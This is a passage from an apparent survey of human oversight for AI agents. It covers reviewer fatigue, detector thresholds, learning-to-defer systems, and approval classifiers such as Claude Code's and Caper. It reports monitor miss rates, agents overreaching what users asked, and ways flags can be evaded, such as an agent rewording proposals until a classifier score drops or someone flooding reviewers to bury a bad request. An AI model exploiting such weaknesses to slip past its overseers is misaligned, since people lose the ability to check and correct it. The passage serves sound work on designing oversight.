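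For example, suppose there are 10,000 sections, and the agent faces a million situations but asks only 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections remain unknown, and the agent guesses wrong about half the time in them, so it makes about 450,000 mistakes. If a mistake causes a catastrophe one time in 40,000 on average, which the proof's assumptions allow, the agent's chance of getting through all million situations without one is about one in 77,000.

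The same paper then proves that the agent can succeed under two conditions. One is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn. The coin tosses break this condition, because describing a policy takes more independent choices as the number of sections grows. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the policies in the class can sort in every possible way. If the proof relies on a finite VC dimension, it also requires that situations don't concentrate too heavily in any small region.

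The other condition is that similar cases call for similar actions, which Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. Let x be the present case and x′ an earlier one. Taking the action the mentor chose for x′ may lower the chance of avoiding catastrophe in x, but by no more than

L × distance between x and x′

where L is a fixed number. An answer about a very similar patient is then almost as safe as a new one. With both conditions in place, the algorithm works as follows:

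1. List a finite set of policies that approximate what the mentor might be doing, and give them equal weight.
2. On a small, random share of steps, ask the mentor and reduce the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
3. On the other steps, pick a policy at random, favouring those with more weight, and see which action it proposes.
4. Find the most similar remembered case in which the mentor chose that same action. If even this case is too different, ask the mentor and remember the answer. Otherwise, take the proposed action.

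The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and it makes fewer as it learns which policies fit the mentor. The similarity check in the last step limits how dangerous each mistake can be, because it allows mistakes only in cases close to one where the mentor took the same action. This check works like a detector's threshold, and it must be stricter the longer the agent will run, because small risks have more time to add up.

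Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the result to agents that also have to do useful work. They illustrate the difficulty with a choice between two unfamiliar actions, one of which leads to "Heaven" forever and the other to "Hell". Unless the agent can ask a mentor, it can learn which is which only by trying one, so it has to guess.

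Their proof has three steps. First, they take any algorithm that learns well when it is always shown the right action, and adapt it to work when it is shown the right action in only a random share of cases. Second, they add the similarity check, which makes the algorithm avoid catastrophe. Third, they show that any algorithm with this kind of safety guarantee also earns nearly as much reward per step as the mentor. It can earn less only by choosing worse actions or by ending up in worse situations, and the guarantee limits both. The agent never needs a reset, and it can handle an unlimited number of different situations.

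The guarantee may take an impractically long time to become useful. In the 2025 paper, the number of questions grows with the number of steps T roughly as T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of features that describe a situation. Leaving out constant factors, this gives:

| Features | Share of steps with a question after a million steps | Steps until the share falls to 1% |
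|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 93% | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

These figures come from an upper bound, so a real agent might need far fewer questions. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is weak when there are many features, and expect that starting with existing data could improve it considerably. But a patient's file has many more than ten relevant features, so the theorem gives the care agent's operator no reason to expect the questions to become rare within a useful period.

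In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that cannot ask for help but can always decline to act. Declining earns nothing and teaches the agent nothing, while acting can earn a limited reward or cause an unlimited loss. They prove that an agent that always acts on its first case, however unfamiliar, can have an infinite expected loss. If every case is far from what the agent knows, it cannot safely learn where acting would help, so it can only keep declining. Their agent loses nothing by declining, whereas the care agent can harm a patient by leaving a request unsettled.

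### When similar cases need different answers

The assumption that similar cases call for similar actions is hardest to defend when a concept breaks down. Plaut and colleagues describe two spots on X-rays, one 3 millimetres wide and the other 3.1. Normally both would carry about the same risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at exactly 3 millimetres, an agent that compared spots by width would wrongly treat them as alike. They argue that a better description of the spots would place them far apart. The agent doesn't need to know this description, as long as it can tell how far a new case is from earlier ones.

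A breakdown detector for a value concept is mainly supposed to provide that ability. Two women might have the same diagnosis and the same directive refusing treatment, but one no longer responds to anything around her, while the other enjoys gardening and asks for antibiotics. Their files might differ by one sentence in a nurse's note. An agent that learned from patients whose past and present wishes agreed would have no evidence that this sentence matters more than a change of address. It would match the second woman to a similar past case and follow her directive without asking.

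Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm needs something like a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and that building one remains a major open problem. The detectors that flagged harmless Swahili and missed lies about failed tools are far from perfect. The 2024 paper proves that without the similarity assumption, an agent can't reliably avoid catastrophe even when the mentor's policies are simple enough to learn, because a single mistake anywhere could be fatal.

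The theorems also assume that the mentor follows one fixed policy and answers the millionth question as well as the first. Tired reviewers would break this assumption, and so would careful reviewers who disagree with each other. One who shares Dworkin's view might uphold the woman's directive, while another who shares Jaworska's might give her the antibiotics. If the first reviewer were on duty, the algorithm would store that answer. When a similar patient arrived the next day, it could classify her case as familiar and withhold treatment without asking anyone.

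## Setting a threshold when reviewers tire

If a miss costs $5 million and reviewers never tire, the care agent's operator should accept about 6,750 false alarms a day. Real reviewers would probably stop reading long before they reached the last one. Lowering the threshold shows reviewers more breakdowns but makes them less likely to recognise each one, so past some point, lowering it further reduces the number of breakdowns the operator catches.

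Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled an automatic alarm and the person who checks it as a single detector. They found that the threshold that works best for the alarm alone does not give the best combined result, and that designers could gain a lot by taking the person's workload into account. According to Wickens and Colcombe, the same analysis shows that an alarm may improve on an unaided person only if its false-alarm rate is fairly low.

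### A simulated reviewer with limited attention

Emre Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity* applies this reasoning to coding agents. A guard, which combines fixed rules with a language model, scores the risk of each action the agent proposes. Actions that score below the threshold run automatically, and the guard sends the rest to a person. Turan labelled the study's 125 actions by hand: 42 safe, 52 in need of approval and 31 to block. Many were deliberately hard to judge. For instance, deleting a folder of downloaded packages looks alarming but does no lasting harm.

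The study gives each decision a cost:

| Correct label | Action runs automatically | Guard escalates it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

With these costs, the policy with the lowest total cost was to escalate almost everything. Turan chose the cost of 50, and a lower figure would have favoured fewer escalations. The other main result does not depend on the costs. To avoid all misses, the guard needed a false-alarm rate of about 100%. With a stronger language model, the guard could safely pass only a small fraction of the actions.

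Since the guard relied so heavily on the reviewer, Turan then simulated one who tires. The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action is

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − C))

where the load is the number of actions reviewed so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer catches everything up to the capacity, then loses two percentage points with each further review. After 40 more reviews the chance reaches 20% and stays there.

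| Capacity C | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When the guard escalates everything, it misses nothing itself, so the whole 39% in the bottom row comes from the reviewer's fatigue. When it escalates 72% of the actions, it misses some dangerous ones, but the reviewer sees only 90 actions and reaches the 20% floor just at the end.

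The simulation had no human participants. Turan assumed the capacity, the slope and the floor, and acknowledges that the result follows directly from assuming that reliability falls. Anthropic's testers did refuse fewer dangerous commands later in a session, which supports a falling curve but not this particular one. Real reviewers also make mistakes when fresh, so they would let more through than the table suggests. The study can therefore show how an operator should respond if people tire in this way, but not that they do.

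### The three thresholds again

Suppose the care agent has one reviewer who follows the same curve, with a capacity of 100, and starts fresh each morning. The day's real breakdowns arrive evenly among the flags. At the middle setting, the first 100 flags get full attention, the next 40 get 60% on average and the other 369 get 20%. The reviewer's average reliability is

(100 × 1 + 40 × 0.6 + 369 × 0.2) / 509 ≈ 39%

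so the reviewer catches about 3.7 of the 9.5 breakdowns that the detector flags.

| Setting | Flags a day | Breakdowns flagged | Average reliability | Breakdowns caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest | 80 | 8.0 | 100% | 8.0 |
| Middle | 509 | 9.5 | 39% | 3.7 |
| Most sensitive | 1,690 | 9.9 | 26% | 2.5 |

The most sensitive setting flags nearly every breakdown but protects patients least, because its flags would take one person 28 hours to review at a minute each, so the reviewer could only skim them. Even the 20% floor may be too high. With a floor of 5%, the reviewer would catch 2.7 breakdowns at the middle setting and 1.2 at the most sensitive one.

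Fatigue does more damage here than in Turan's simulation because breakdowns are so rare. Two thirds of the actions in that simulation needed approval or blocking, so a guard that sent fewer actions to its reviewer often let dangerous ones through. The care agent's operator can cut the flags from 1,690 to 80, and the detector will miss only 1.9 more breakdowns.

### When attention sets the threshold

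The simulation finds the best threshold by trying one after another. A general condition follows from the same assumptions. Rank the day's requests from most to least suspicious and flag the top n. Let B be the number of breakdowns that day, S(n) the expected number among the flagged requests, and r(n) the average reliability of a reviewer who receives n flags. With M as the loss from a miss and F as the cost of handling a flag, the day's expected cost is

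M·(B − S(n)·r(n)) + F·n

One more flag adds p to S, where p is the chance that the next request in the ranking is a breakdown. It also lowers r by a small amount, |r′|, and this affects all S breakdowns among the flags. The cost is lowest when the gain from the extra flag just covers both the lost attention and the handling cost:

M·(p·r − S·|r′|) = F

Solving for p gives the chance of a breakdown at which the operator should stop flagging:

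p = F/(M·r) + S·|r′|/r

For a perfect reviewer who never tires, r is 1 and |r′| is 0, which gives the earlier rule, p = F/M. For a reviewer who does tire, the part that contains M shrinks as the loss grows, leaving

p = S·|r′|/r

As misses become more harmful, a tireless reviewer's threshold keeps falling towards zero, but a tiring reviewer's threshold stops at a level that depends only on how attention declines and how many breakdowns are already among the flags.

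The best number of flags for the care agent's reviewer is about 106 a day, which catches 8.3 of the 10 breakdowns. The last of those flags has about a one-in-105 chance of being real. Raising the loss from $5,000 to $5 million changes the best number by less than one flag. With tireless reviewers, the same increase raised the false alarms from 500 to 6,750. At the middle setting, each extra flag loses about nine times as many catches as it gains.

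The loss still matters to other decisions. At $5 million each, the 1.7 breakdowns that get through would cost about $8.6 million a day, and moving the threshold can't reduce that. An operator facing such losses would need to improve the detector, add reviewers or stop letting the agent settle these requests.

### Thresholds that follow the reviewer's day

A fixed threshold doesn't adjust to the reviewer's workload that day. If only 20 flags have arrived by late afternoon, the reviewer has attention to spare, and the operator could lower the threshold for the last few hours. Researchers studying "learning to defer", the problem of when a model should pass a case to a person, have begun to build systems that make this kind of adjustment.

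*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes FALCON, a system that decides whether a classifier or a person should label each image, based on the image and how many the person has already labelled. The person's accuracy rises during a short warm-up, then falls along an S-shaped curve. FALCON learns by trial and error in simulated sessions of 100 or 200 images, with limits on the share it can pass to the person.

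The researchers compared FALCON with four earlier methods that assume constant human skill. They tested the methods on small photographs from 100 categories and averaged accuracy over different ways of dividing the work. FALCON beat the best earlier method by 0.8 percentage points when the simulated person barely tired, by 3.8 points under normal fatigue and by 5.0 points under rapid fatigue. When the person barely tired, dividing the work brought no clear benefit over giving it all to one side.

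Zhang and colleagues also tried a fatigue curve from real mammogram readers, whose rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, and FALCON still did best. But the decision-makers remained simulated. In the model, every case is equally tiring and people recover only between sessions. A request like that of the woman with dementia and pneumonia would probably tire a reviewer more than one for a hearing aid.

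FALCON would also need a different objective to suit the care agent. It maximises accuracy, which counts every error equally, and an agent that never asked about anything would already be right on 99.9% of requests. When the reviewer tires, FALCON leaves more images to a classifier that has a fair chance of being right, but at a concept breakdown the care agent can fall back only on whichever reading it happened to learn.

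In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) present a system that learns how a person's accuracy changes over a session, rather than assuming a particular fatigue curve. It also takes into account whether the person's recent answers were correct. They tested it on the actual answers of three people who had each labelled 200 images. Accuracy was 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points higher than with a method that ignores time, although the smallest gain may be due to chance.

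In simulations based on the same three people, withholding the feedback on recent answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 points, because the system had already learned each person's usual pattern. Feedback mattered more when someone departed from that pattern. Mou and colleagues point out, however, that the system learns about a person's accuracy only from their answers, so if it has nearly stopped requesting them, it can't detect that the person has recovered.

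*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies a problem closer to a rota of reviewers. Its method chooses among experts who come and go and whose skill changes, and it receives feedback only on the option it chose. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the method's average loss approaches that of the best fixed rule of a simple kind. In general, the bound on the gap shrinks with the cube root of the number of cases, so making it ten times smaller takes about 1,000 times as many cases. Because the guarantee covers only average loss, it does not rule out rare catastrophes.

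Such systems have to find out whether the person was right. Dang and colleagues say the problem would be ill-posed without a consistent source of truth to judge the experts against. Many flags about value concepts have no such source.

### Reviewers who disagree

Turan had a language model play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement on the 125 actions, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45, so the share of actions that need a person's attention is 30% or 64%, depending on which reviewer is right. An operator has to decide that before working out S(n), the number of breakdowns among the flags.

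The simulated reviewers may have disagreed partly because their roles called for different levels of caution, but people disagree about as much. Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, had three computer science students judge 156 actions that an AI agent might take, such as permanently deleting a file when the user had asked it to tidy a folder. Their agreement on whether the agent should act was 0.54 on a similar scale. It fell to 0.44 when they also had to say whether the agent should ask permission, request a missing fact or refuse. All three agreed on 79 of the actions.

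Agreement was far lower when people had to choose when to step in. Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, gave three annotators the same instructions and a record of a coding agent's 56 steps. They marked eight, six and 15 steps as needing intervention, and no step appeared on all three lists. Agreement was 0.05, barely above chance. The figure is imprecise because it comes from a single record with few marked steps, but it suggests that a reviewer who doesn't object at a given step isn't always being inattentive.

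Training can make reviewers agree. In *How Brittle is Agent Safety* (2025), experts who had practiced with detailed guidelines reached a kappa of 0.82 on which steps of a task were harmful. A health system could similarly train its reviewers to follow Dworkin and give priority to the earlier directive. They would then agree about the woman with dementia, but that would not show that Dworkin was right.

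Disagreement also makes fatigue harder to measure. A reviewer who approves a request that the operator's experts would have stopped may be tired or may hold a different view. The operator can partly separate the two by comparing the same reviewer's answers to similar requests early and late in a shift, because a difference of opinion shouldn't grow as the shift goes on.

### When more flags still help

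The case for a stricter threshold is weak if the operator can hire more reviewers. On the curve with a capacity of 100, six reviewers could share the middle setting's 509 flags and catch all 9.5 breakdowns among them. Seventeen could handle the most sensitive setting and catch 9.9. The size of the loss then matters again, because it determines how many reviewers are worth paying for. Handling 1,690 flags instead of 80 costs about $8,000 more a day at $5 per flag, which is little if each of the 1.9 extra catches prevents a $5 million loss. The extra reviewers would still face the prevalence effect.

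*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal controls on AI agents, suggests responding to a flood of escalations by narrowing the agent's scope or requiring a second approver. Narrowing the scope reduces the number of flags without raising the threshold. Requiring a second approver doubles the number of reviews, which could worsen fatigue unless new people do the extra work. Someone who wants a bad request approved may also cause a flood deliberately, to try to bury it among harmless ones.

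Fatigue may also be too mild to matter. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed the work of 360 experts who read mammograms from 1,069,566 women in England. The share of cancers the experts found did not change over 200 cases read without a break of 20 minutes or more. They also raised fewer false alarms as the session went on, recalling 4.66% of women for further tests at the start and 3.24% by the 200th case.

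The experts chose when to take breaks, so they may have stopped before they tired. But recalls also fell when the researchers compared only sessions of similar length. In part of the data, two experts read the same cases in opposite orders and both showed the decline, so easier cases late in a session can't explain it. A Norwegian study that the paper cites did find a drop of about 5% in cancers detected over the first 100 cases.

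This is the best evidence that careful review of rare targets can last for hours. About 1% of the women had cancer, so targets were rarer than they are among the care agent's flags at the middle setting. However, the experts were highly trained and knew that a miss could cost a life. They also formed their own judgement from an image, whereas a care reviewer receives a proposed decision and can approve it with one click.

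The mammogram curve that Zhang and colleagues used shows how much depends on what happens after the first 100 cases. The table gives the number of breakdowns that one care reviewer would catch under different assumptions:

| Reviewer | 80 flags | 509 flags | 1,690 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never tires | 8.0 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Falls from 78% to 66% over 100 flags, then holds steady | 5.9 | 6.4 | 6.6 |
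| Falls from 78% to 66% over 100 flags, then keeps falling at that rate | 5.9 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Follows the simulated curve with a capacity of 100 | 8.0 | 3.7 | 2.5 |

The two middle rows are identical for the first 100 flags but lead to opposite choices of threshold. An operator who tested reviewers only in short sessions couldn't tell which row applied.

The order of the flags also matters. If requests can wait for the day's flags to be sorted, the reviewer can start with the most suspicious ones and reach the doubtful ones only when tired. On the simulated curve, the three settings would then catch 8.0, 8.6 and 8.7 breakdowns, so extra flags would no longer do harm. This depends on the detector ranking real breakdowns near the top. Detectors that reacted to style often failed to do so.

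The simulated reviewer approves any flagged request they are too tired to examine. If a tired reviewer instead leaves flags unanswered, and unanswered flags stay blocked, extra flags delay requests instead of letting breakdowns through. At the middle setting, a reviewer who properly examined 39% of the flags and left the rest would catch about 3.7 of the 9.5 flagged breakdowns, and the other 5.8 would stay blocked. About 300 sound requests would also still be waiting at the end of the day.

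Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, study a queue of this kind. They cite Facebook's figures for 2023, which work out to about four million posts a month per reviewer. An automatic decision to keep or remove a post stands while it waits for review. Their algorithm queues a post only if the harm a review could prevent outweighs the delay to other posts, which it estimates from the number of similar posts already waiting. The effective threshold therefore rises as the queue grows. The model accounts for reviewers' limited time but not for rote approval, because it assumes that reviewers never make mistakes.

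An operator can also remove quick approval. Anthropic designed Claude Code's classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending a user's secrets to an outside service. To take one of these actions, the user has to leave automatic mode or run the command themselves. This works for actions that can safely be delayed or abandoned. A request for antibiotics can't stay blocked for long, so the health system still needs a reviewer with enough attention left to read it.

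## Ways to miss less without interrupting more

Besides hiring reviewers and moving the threshold, an operator can change what happens between the detector's score and the reviewer's decision. For example, software can check each flag before a person sees it, or the agent can try another route when a flag stops it. These changes affect how many breakdowns get through, how many flags reach a person, and how much work the agent finishes, and improving one of these often worsens another.

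### A second look at each block

The classifier that approves or blocks actions in Claude Code works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no, with an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it blocks the action, a second stage receives the same input and reasons through it before deciding. In March 2026 Anthropic reported these error rates:

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
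|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The ordinary actions were 10,000 tool calls from Anthropic employees, and the overreaching ones were 52 real cases in which the agent tried to do more than the user wanted.

The second stage can only release actions the first has blocked, so adding it can't reduce misses. It released about 95% of the wrongly blocked actions, but also about 11% of the overreaching ones the first stage had correctly blocked.

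Anthropic could also have reduced false blocks by raising the first stage's threshold for blocking. If that stage's scores followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions would have missed about 41% of the overreaching ones. The two stages together missed 17%, so the second stage's reasoning made the classifier better at telling the two kinds of action apart, as well as less likely to block. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

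Suppose the care agent's operator added a second stage that released the same shares of true and false flags:

| Detector setting | Flags before the second stage | Flags sent to the reviewer | Breakdowns among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest | 80 | 10 | 7.1 |
| Middle | 509 | 32 | 8.4 |
| Most sensitive | 1,690 | 88 | 8.8 |

A single reviewer who tires according to the simulated fatigue curve could catch at most 8.3 breakdowns a day without a second stage. Adding that stage makes the most sensitive of the three settings the best one, because software, which doesn't tire, handles most of the false alarms.

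These shares may be too optimistic for value concepts. Most of the misses Anthropic examined came from reading a user's words as permission for more than they covered. A second stage could make a similar mistake with the woman who has dementia and pneumonia, releasing the flag because she has a valid directive refusing antibiotics. The operator could reduce this risk by allowing a release only for reasons that don't depend on the disputed concept. The second stage could then clear the hearing-aid request because the directive covers only resuscitation, but a directive refusing antibiotics would not be enough to clear the woman's case.

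The classifier's accuracy also depends on what it reads. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that they can't sway the classifier's decision. A version that read the agent's actions but not the user's messages missed the fewest overreaching actions, but it blocked actions users had plainly asked for. After Anthropic later gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public, its miss rate on synthetic attacks devised with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic did not report how the change affected false blocks.

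### Running the command first

More reasoning about a command can't reveal effects that its text doesn't show. A command to rebuild a program might delete temporary files in one project and source code in another, depending on a script it calls. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested a system called Caper that runs each command before deciding whether to approve it.

Caper saves a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace, disconnects the workspace from the network and runs the command. It then gives a model a short report of which files changed, which passwords or keys the command read, and where it tried to connect. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

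Caper was tested on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command ran a tool that destroyed a file. Each task had a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Caper blocked the command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and 1.0% of the harmless twins. Without the report of observed effects, the same model blocked 61.8% of the twins. Having the model predict the effects instead reduced harm, but it still blocked 61.8% of the twins because it remained unsure what the tool would do.

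This is a much larger improvement than the second stage of reasoning made. However, the test suited Caper well, since every danger was hidden in a tool. In a broader set of 682 tasks, Caper reduced the share that ended in harm from 19.7% to 6.7%. But the share that the agent completed safely also fell, from 57.4% to 48.6%, because the agent declined or paused more often.

A trial run is also useless if its effects can't be contained. Restoring a snapshot doesn't unsend an email, and a tool may behave differently the next time it runs. For the care agent, a trial run could show that a decision would cancel a prescription or notify a relative, but not whether the woman's directive or her present wishes should count.

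### Blocks that don't end the task

A false alarm does less harm if the agent can continue working. When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, it tells the agent why and instructs it to find a safer approach without trying to get around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system prompts the user. In the March version, if there was no way to prompt a user, the system ended the process.

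At a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per step, about a third of 100-step tasks would have at least one false block. If false blocks were independent, only one task in 160,000 would have three in a row. But a retry will often resemble the blocked attempt. If each retry had a 50% chance of another false block, about one task in ten would reach the user, still far fewer than a third.

Retries also give a harmful action more chances to get through. If the classifier independently had a 17% chance of missing each attempt, at least one of three attempts at the same harmful result would get through 43% of the time. The real risk is probably lower, since a classifier that flags the first attempt should usually flag similar ones. But an agent that keeps varying its approach may eventually find a version the classifier misses.

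In one case Wu and colleagues describe, a user asked the agent to update a database, but the project's update command would also have deleted three tables. After Caper blocked the command, the agent retried by backing up the database and running only the part that did the update. Overall, the agent safely completed 60.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper and 17.6% with no approval system. The evidence from the trial run seems to explain most of the improvement, because four other systems also returned reasons and none got above 19%.

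If a flag stopped the care agent from withholding antibiotics, the agent could ask a nurse what the woman wants now. It might also reword its proposal until the score fell below the threshold. The operator should therefore count blocks for each patient, since an agent that handles thousands of patients could try twice with each without ever being blocked three times in a row on the same decision.

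### Flags that show likelihood

A detector can show how likely each flag is to be real, instead of sending every flag with the same urgency. In 1988 Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested such a display on only four people, who tracked a target while judging whether a set of numbers contained a signal. They found that the display could help people divide their attention without necessarily adding to their workload.

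Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, compared three systems in the simulated chemical plant. All three raised 68 alerts for every 100 containers, and the 44 students could not check whether an alert was true:

| System | Type of alert | Share that were true | Alerts students responded to |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level | Alarm | 43% | 38 of 68 |
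| Two levels | Alarm | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Warning | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Three levels | Alarm | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Stronger warning | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | Weaker warning | 18% | 1 of 34 |

Students with graded alerts made fewer needless repairs, but they did not miss significantly fewer faults. In the two-level system, about half of the real faults were among the warnings, and students ignored most of those.

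A single, stricter alarm may work better. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey added one to the comparison in *Do We Really Need More Stages?* and found that students who used it missed the fewest faults, even though the alarm itself missed more than the other systems did. It was right 69% of the time, and students trusted it enough to act on its alarms. Simulations of tired reviewers also show a benefit from a stricter threshold.

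But 30% of the containers were faulty, and students had only a few seconds to decide. When other students could check the containers, graded alerts no longer reduced errors, but they saved time because students checked 92% of the warnings and only 37% of the alarms.

The care agent's operator could label the 80 highest-scoring flags each day at the middle setting "likely" and the other 429 "possible". The first group would contain 8.0 breakdowns and the second 1.5. Even a "likely" flag would be right only 10% of the time, less often than the weaker warnings that students almost always ignored. It was sensible for the students to ignore those warnings because they lost as many points for a needless repair as for a missed fault. A care reviewer also needs to know what could go wrong, so a label such as "possible death against the patient's wishes" might work better than "10% likely". The experiments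 did not test such labels.

### What can still be undone

An agent could interrupt people only when a mistake would be hard to reverse. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts an agent's tool calls into five classes, from those that change nothing to those that nobody can reverse. A change counts as exactly reversible only if someone has recorded the earlier state, the agent can restore it without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change.

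The researchers applied several rules to 2,158 recorded runs of one model and counted where each rule would have asked for approval. In 29 runs, they could link a successful attack to a particular action:

| When the rule asks | Attack actions stopped for approval | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Severe actions only | 9 of 29 | 1,087 |
| Any action that changes something | 18 of 29 | 1,895 |
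| Actions that are hard to undo, including possible leaks | 29 of 29 | 1,904 |

The reversibility rule stopped more attacks but did not reduce interruptions. It caught all 11 of the extra attacks by treating a web visit as a possible leak, since an agent can send out private information in the address it requests. The result is better evidence for watching where information goes than for sorting actions by whether people can undo them.

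One reason for the lack of savings may be that few changes are fully reversible. The researchers also classified 536 tools. Of the 203 that changed something, they classed only 31 as exactly reversible. Even that count may be too high, because when one of the researchers reviewed 148 of the tools with help from an AI, he agreed with the original class for 75 and rated 67 as harder to undo. Restoring an old copy of a file, for instance, can erase a colleague's later work. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) similarly argues that designers should judge an undo by its consequences, since cancelling a tool call doesn't remove data that someone has already copied.

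Reversibility could still help the care agent's operator decide where to direct reviewers' attention. Suppose one request in ten is irreversible, and breakdowns are equally common among those and the rest. The operator could use the most sensitive setting for irreversible requests and the strictest for the others. This would produce about 241 flags a day, enough work for three reviewers, instead of 80. The detector would miss an irreversible breakdown about once every 100 days, compared with once every five days under the strictest setting throughout.

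Small irreversible steps can also add up without any of them seeming worth flagging. *The Controllability Trap* (2026), a proposal for governing military AI agents, suggests an "irreversibility budget". Each action gets a score from 0 to 1, and the agent must stop for human approval once the total reaches a limit. A health system could use one to limit how many minor refusals the agent makes for one patient before someone reviews them together.

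Whether an action counts as reversible can depend on the value concept that has broken down. A doctor can stop a course of antibiotics, so treating the woman seems to leave the choice open. Someone who gives priority to her directive might reply that nobody can undo treatment she had refused.

### Fewer, larger questions

Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single commands, so they may engage more with a question about the whole task. An operator could also have people set rules for categories of action before the agent starts.

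In the experiment on a simulated day of email, travel and shopping, standing rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9. But people with rules let more of the assistant's excessive actions through, and they saved little or no time once Yan included the time they spent writing the rules.

Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. People approved the other 133 when the assistant asked. The "never" rules blocked 31 excessive actions, but they also blocked 11 actions that the day's tasks required.

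People also contradicted their own earlier answers. Before the simulated day, they had said the assistant should never take certain actions. When an "ask" rule later sent them 56 of those actions for approval, they approved 24. They may have had good reasons to change their minds.

A health system could decide more cases in advance by giving the care agent a rule such as "if a directive refuses treatment that the patient now requests, start the treatment and call a doctor". Doctors, lawyers and patients' families could spend weeks discussing the rule, whereas a reviewer has perhaps a minute to judge a flag. The rule would cover the woman's request and others like it, but not kinds of breakdown its writers hadn't imagined. It might also apply to patients who request treatment only because they are temporarily confused.

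A prompt can state the combined consequence of several steps instead of asking about a whole category. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, this had no clear advantage over a log of the same facts. The results were much clearer when software used the same information to block actions directly. Blocking cut one agent's harmful actions from 52 to 6 in 120 attacked runs, while the harmless tasks it completed fell only from 104 to 100 out of 120.

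The software compared each action with the user's restriction, such as "send the auditor summary totals only". When the researchers removed that comparison, false alerts rose from 5 to 15 in 120 harmless cases, and the software caught far fewer violations that depended on earlier steps. The result is promising for restrictions with a clear meaning, but comparing actions with the woman's directive would raise no alert about withholding antibiotics.

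### Planted breakdowns

Airport security staff search for weapons that almost never appear, so they face the prevalence effect every day. Many countries require airport scanners to add images of weapons to the X-rays of some bags. Airports use these images to improve detection and to identify staff who miss too many threats (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). The images sometimes look unrealistic, which could make them less effective.

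Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether planted targets help people find real ones in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for the letter T among L shapes. A T appeared in 10% of the 250 ordinary displays. When the researchers added 50 displays with feedback, students found more of the real targets, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. Scattering the extra displays through the session worked as well as presenting them together.

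A later experiment suggested that planted targets help mainly because people come to expect more targets, rather than because they get feedback. When students searched for both a T and an O, they improved more on whichever letter the researchers planted more often.

At the care agent's middle setting, the operator would have to add 46 planted breakdowns a day to raise the share of flags that are real or planted breakdowns from 1.9% to 10%. Checking the planted ones would take one reviewer about 46 minutes a day. If they all involved outdated directives, the reviewer might get better at noticing those but not other breakdowns, such as a relative pressing a patient to refuse treatment.

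Planted cases also let the operator measure r(n), the chance that a reviewer who receives n flags catches a real breakdown among them. The operator knows how many breakdowns there were to catch, which an ordinary approval log doesn't show, and can compare catches early and late in a shift. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers was a test of this kind.

It takes time to get a useful estimate of how often a reviewer catches breakdowns. If a reviewer catches 80 of 100 planted breakdowns, the true rate is probably between 71% and 87%. At five planted cases a day, collecting 100 from early in the shift and 100 from late in the shift would take 40 working days. The software should place the planted cases at random, and approving one must not affect a real patient.

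The hardest cases have no agreed answer, so the operator could test whether the reviewer noticed the conflict instead of marking the decision right or wrong. A reviewer who wrote "her directive refuses antibiotics, but she is asking for them" would pass whatever they decided, while one who wrote only "directive valid" would fail.

### When nobody answers

Reviewers may leave a flag unanswered because they are tired or the queue is too long. If the request stays blocked, fatigue causes delay, as it did for the 300 or so sound requests left waiting at the end of the care reviewer's day. If the flag expires and the agent goes ahead, fatigue causes misses.

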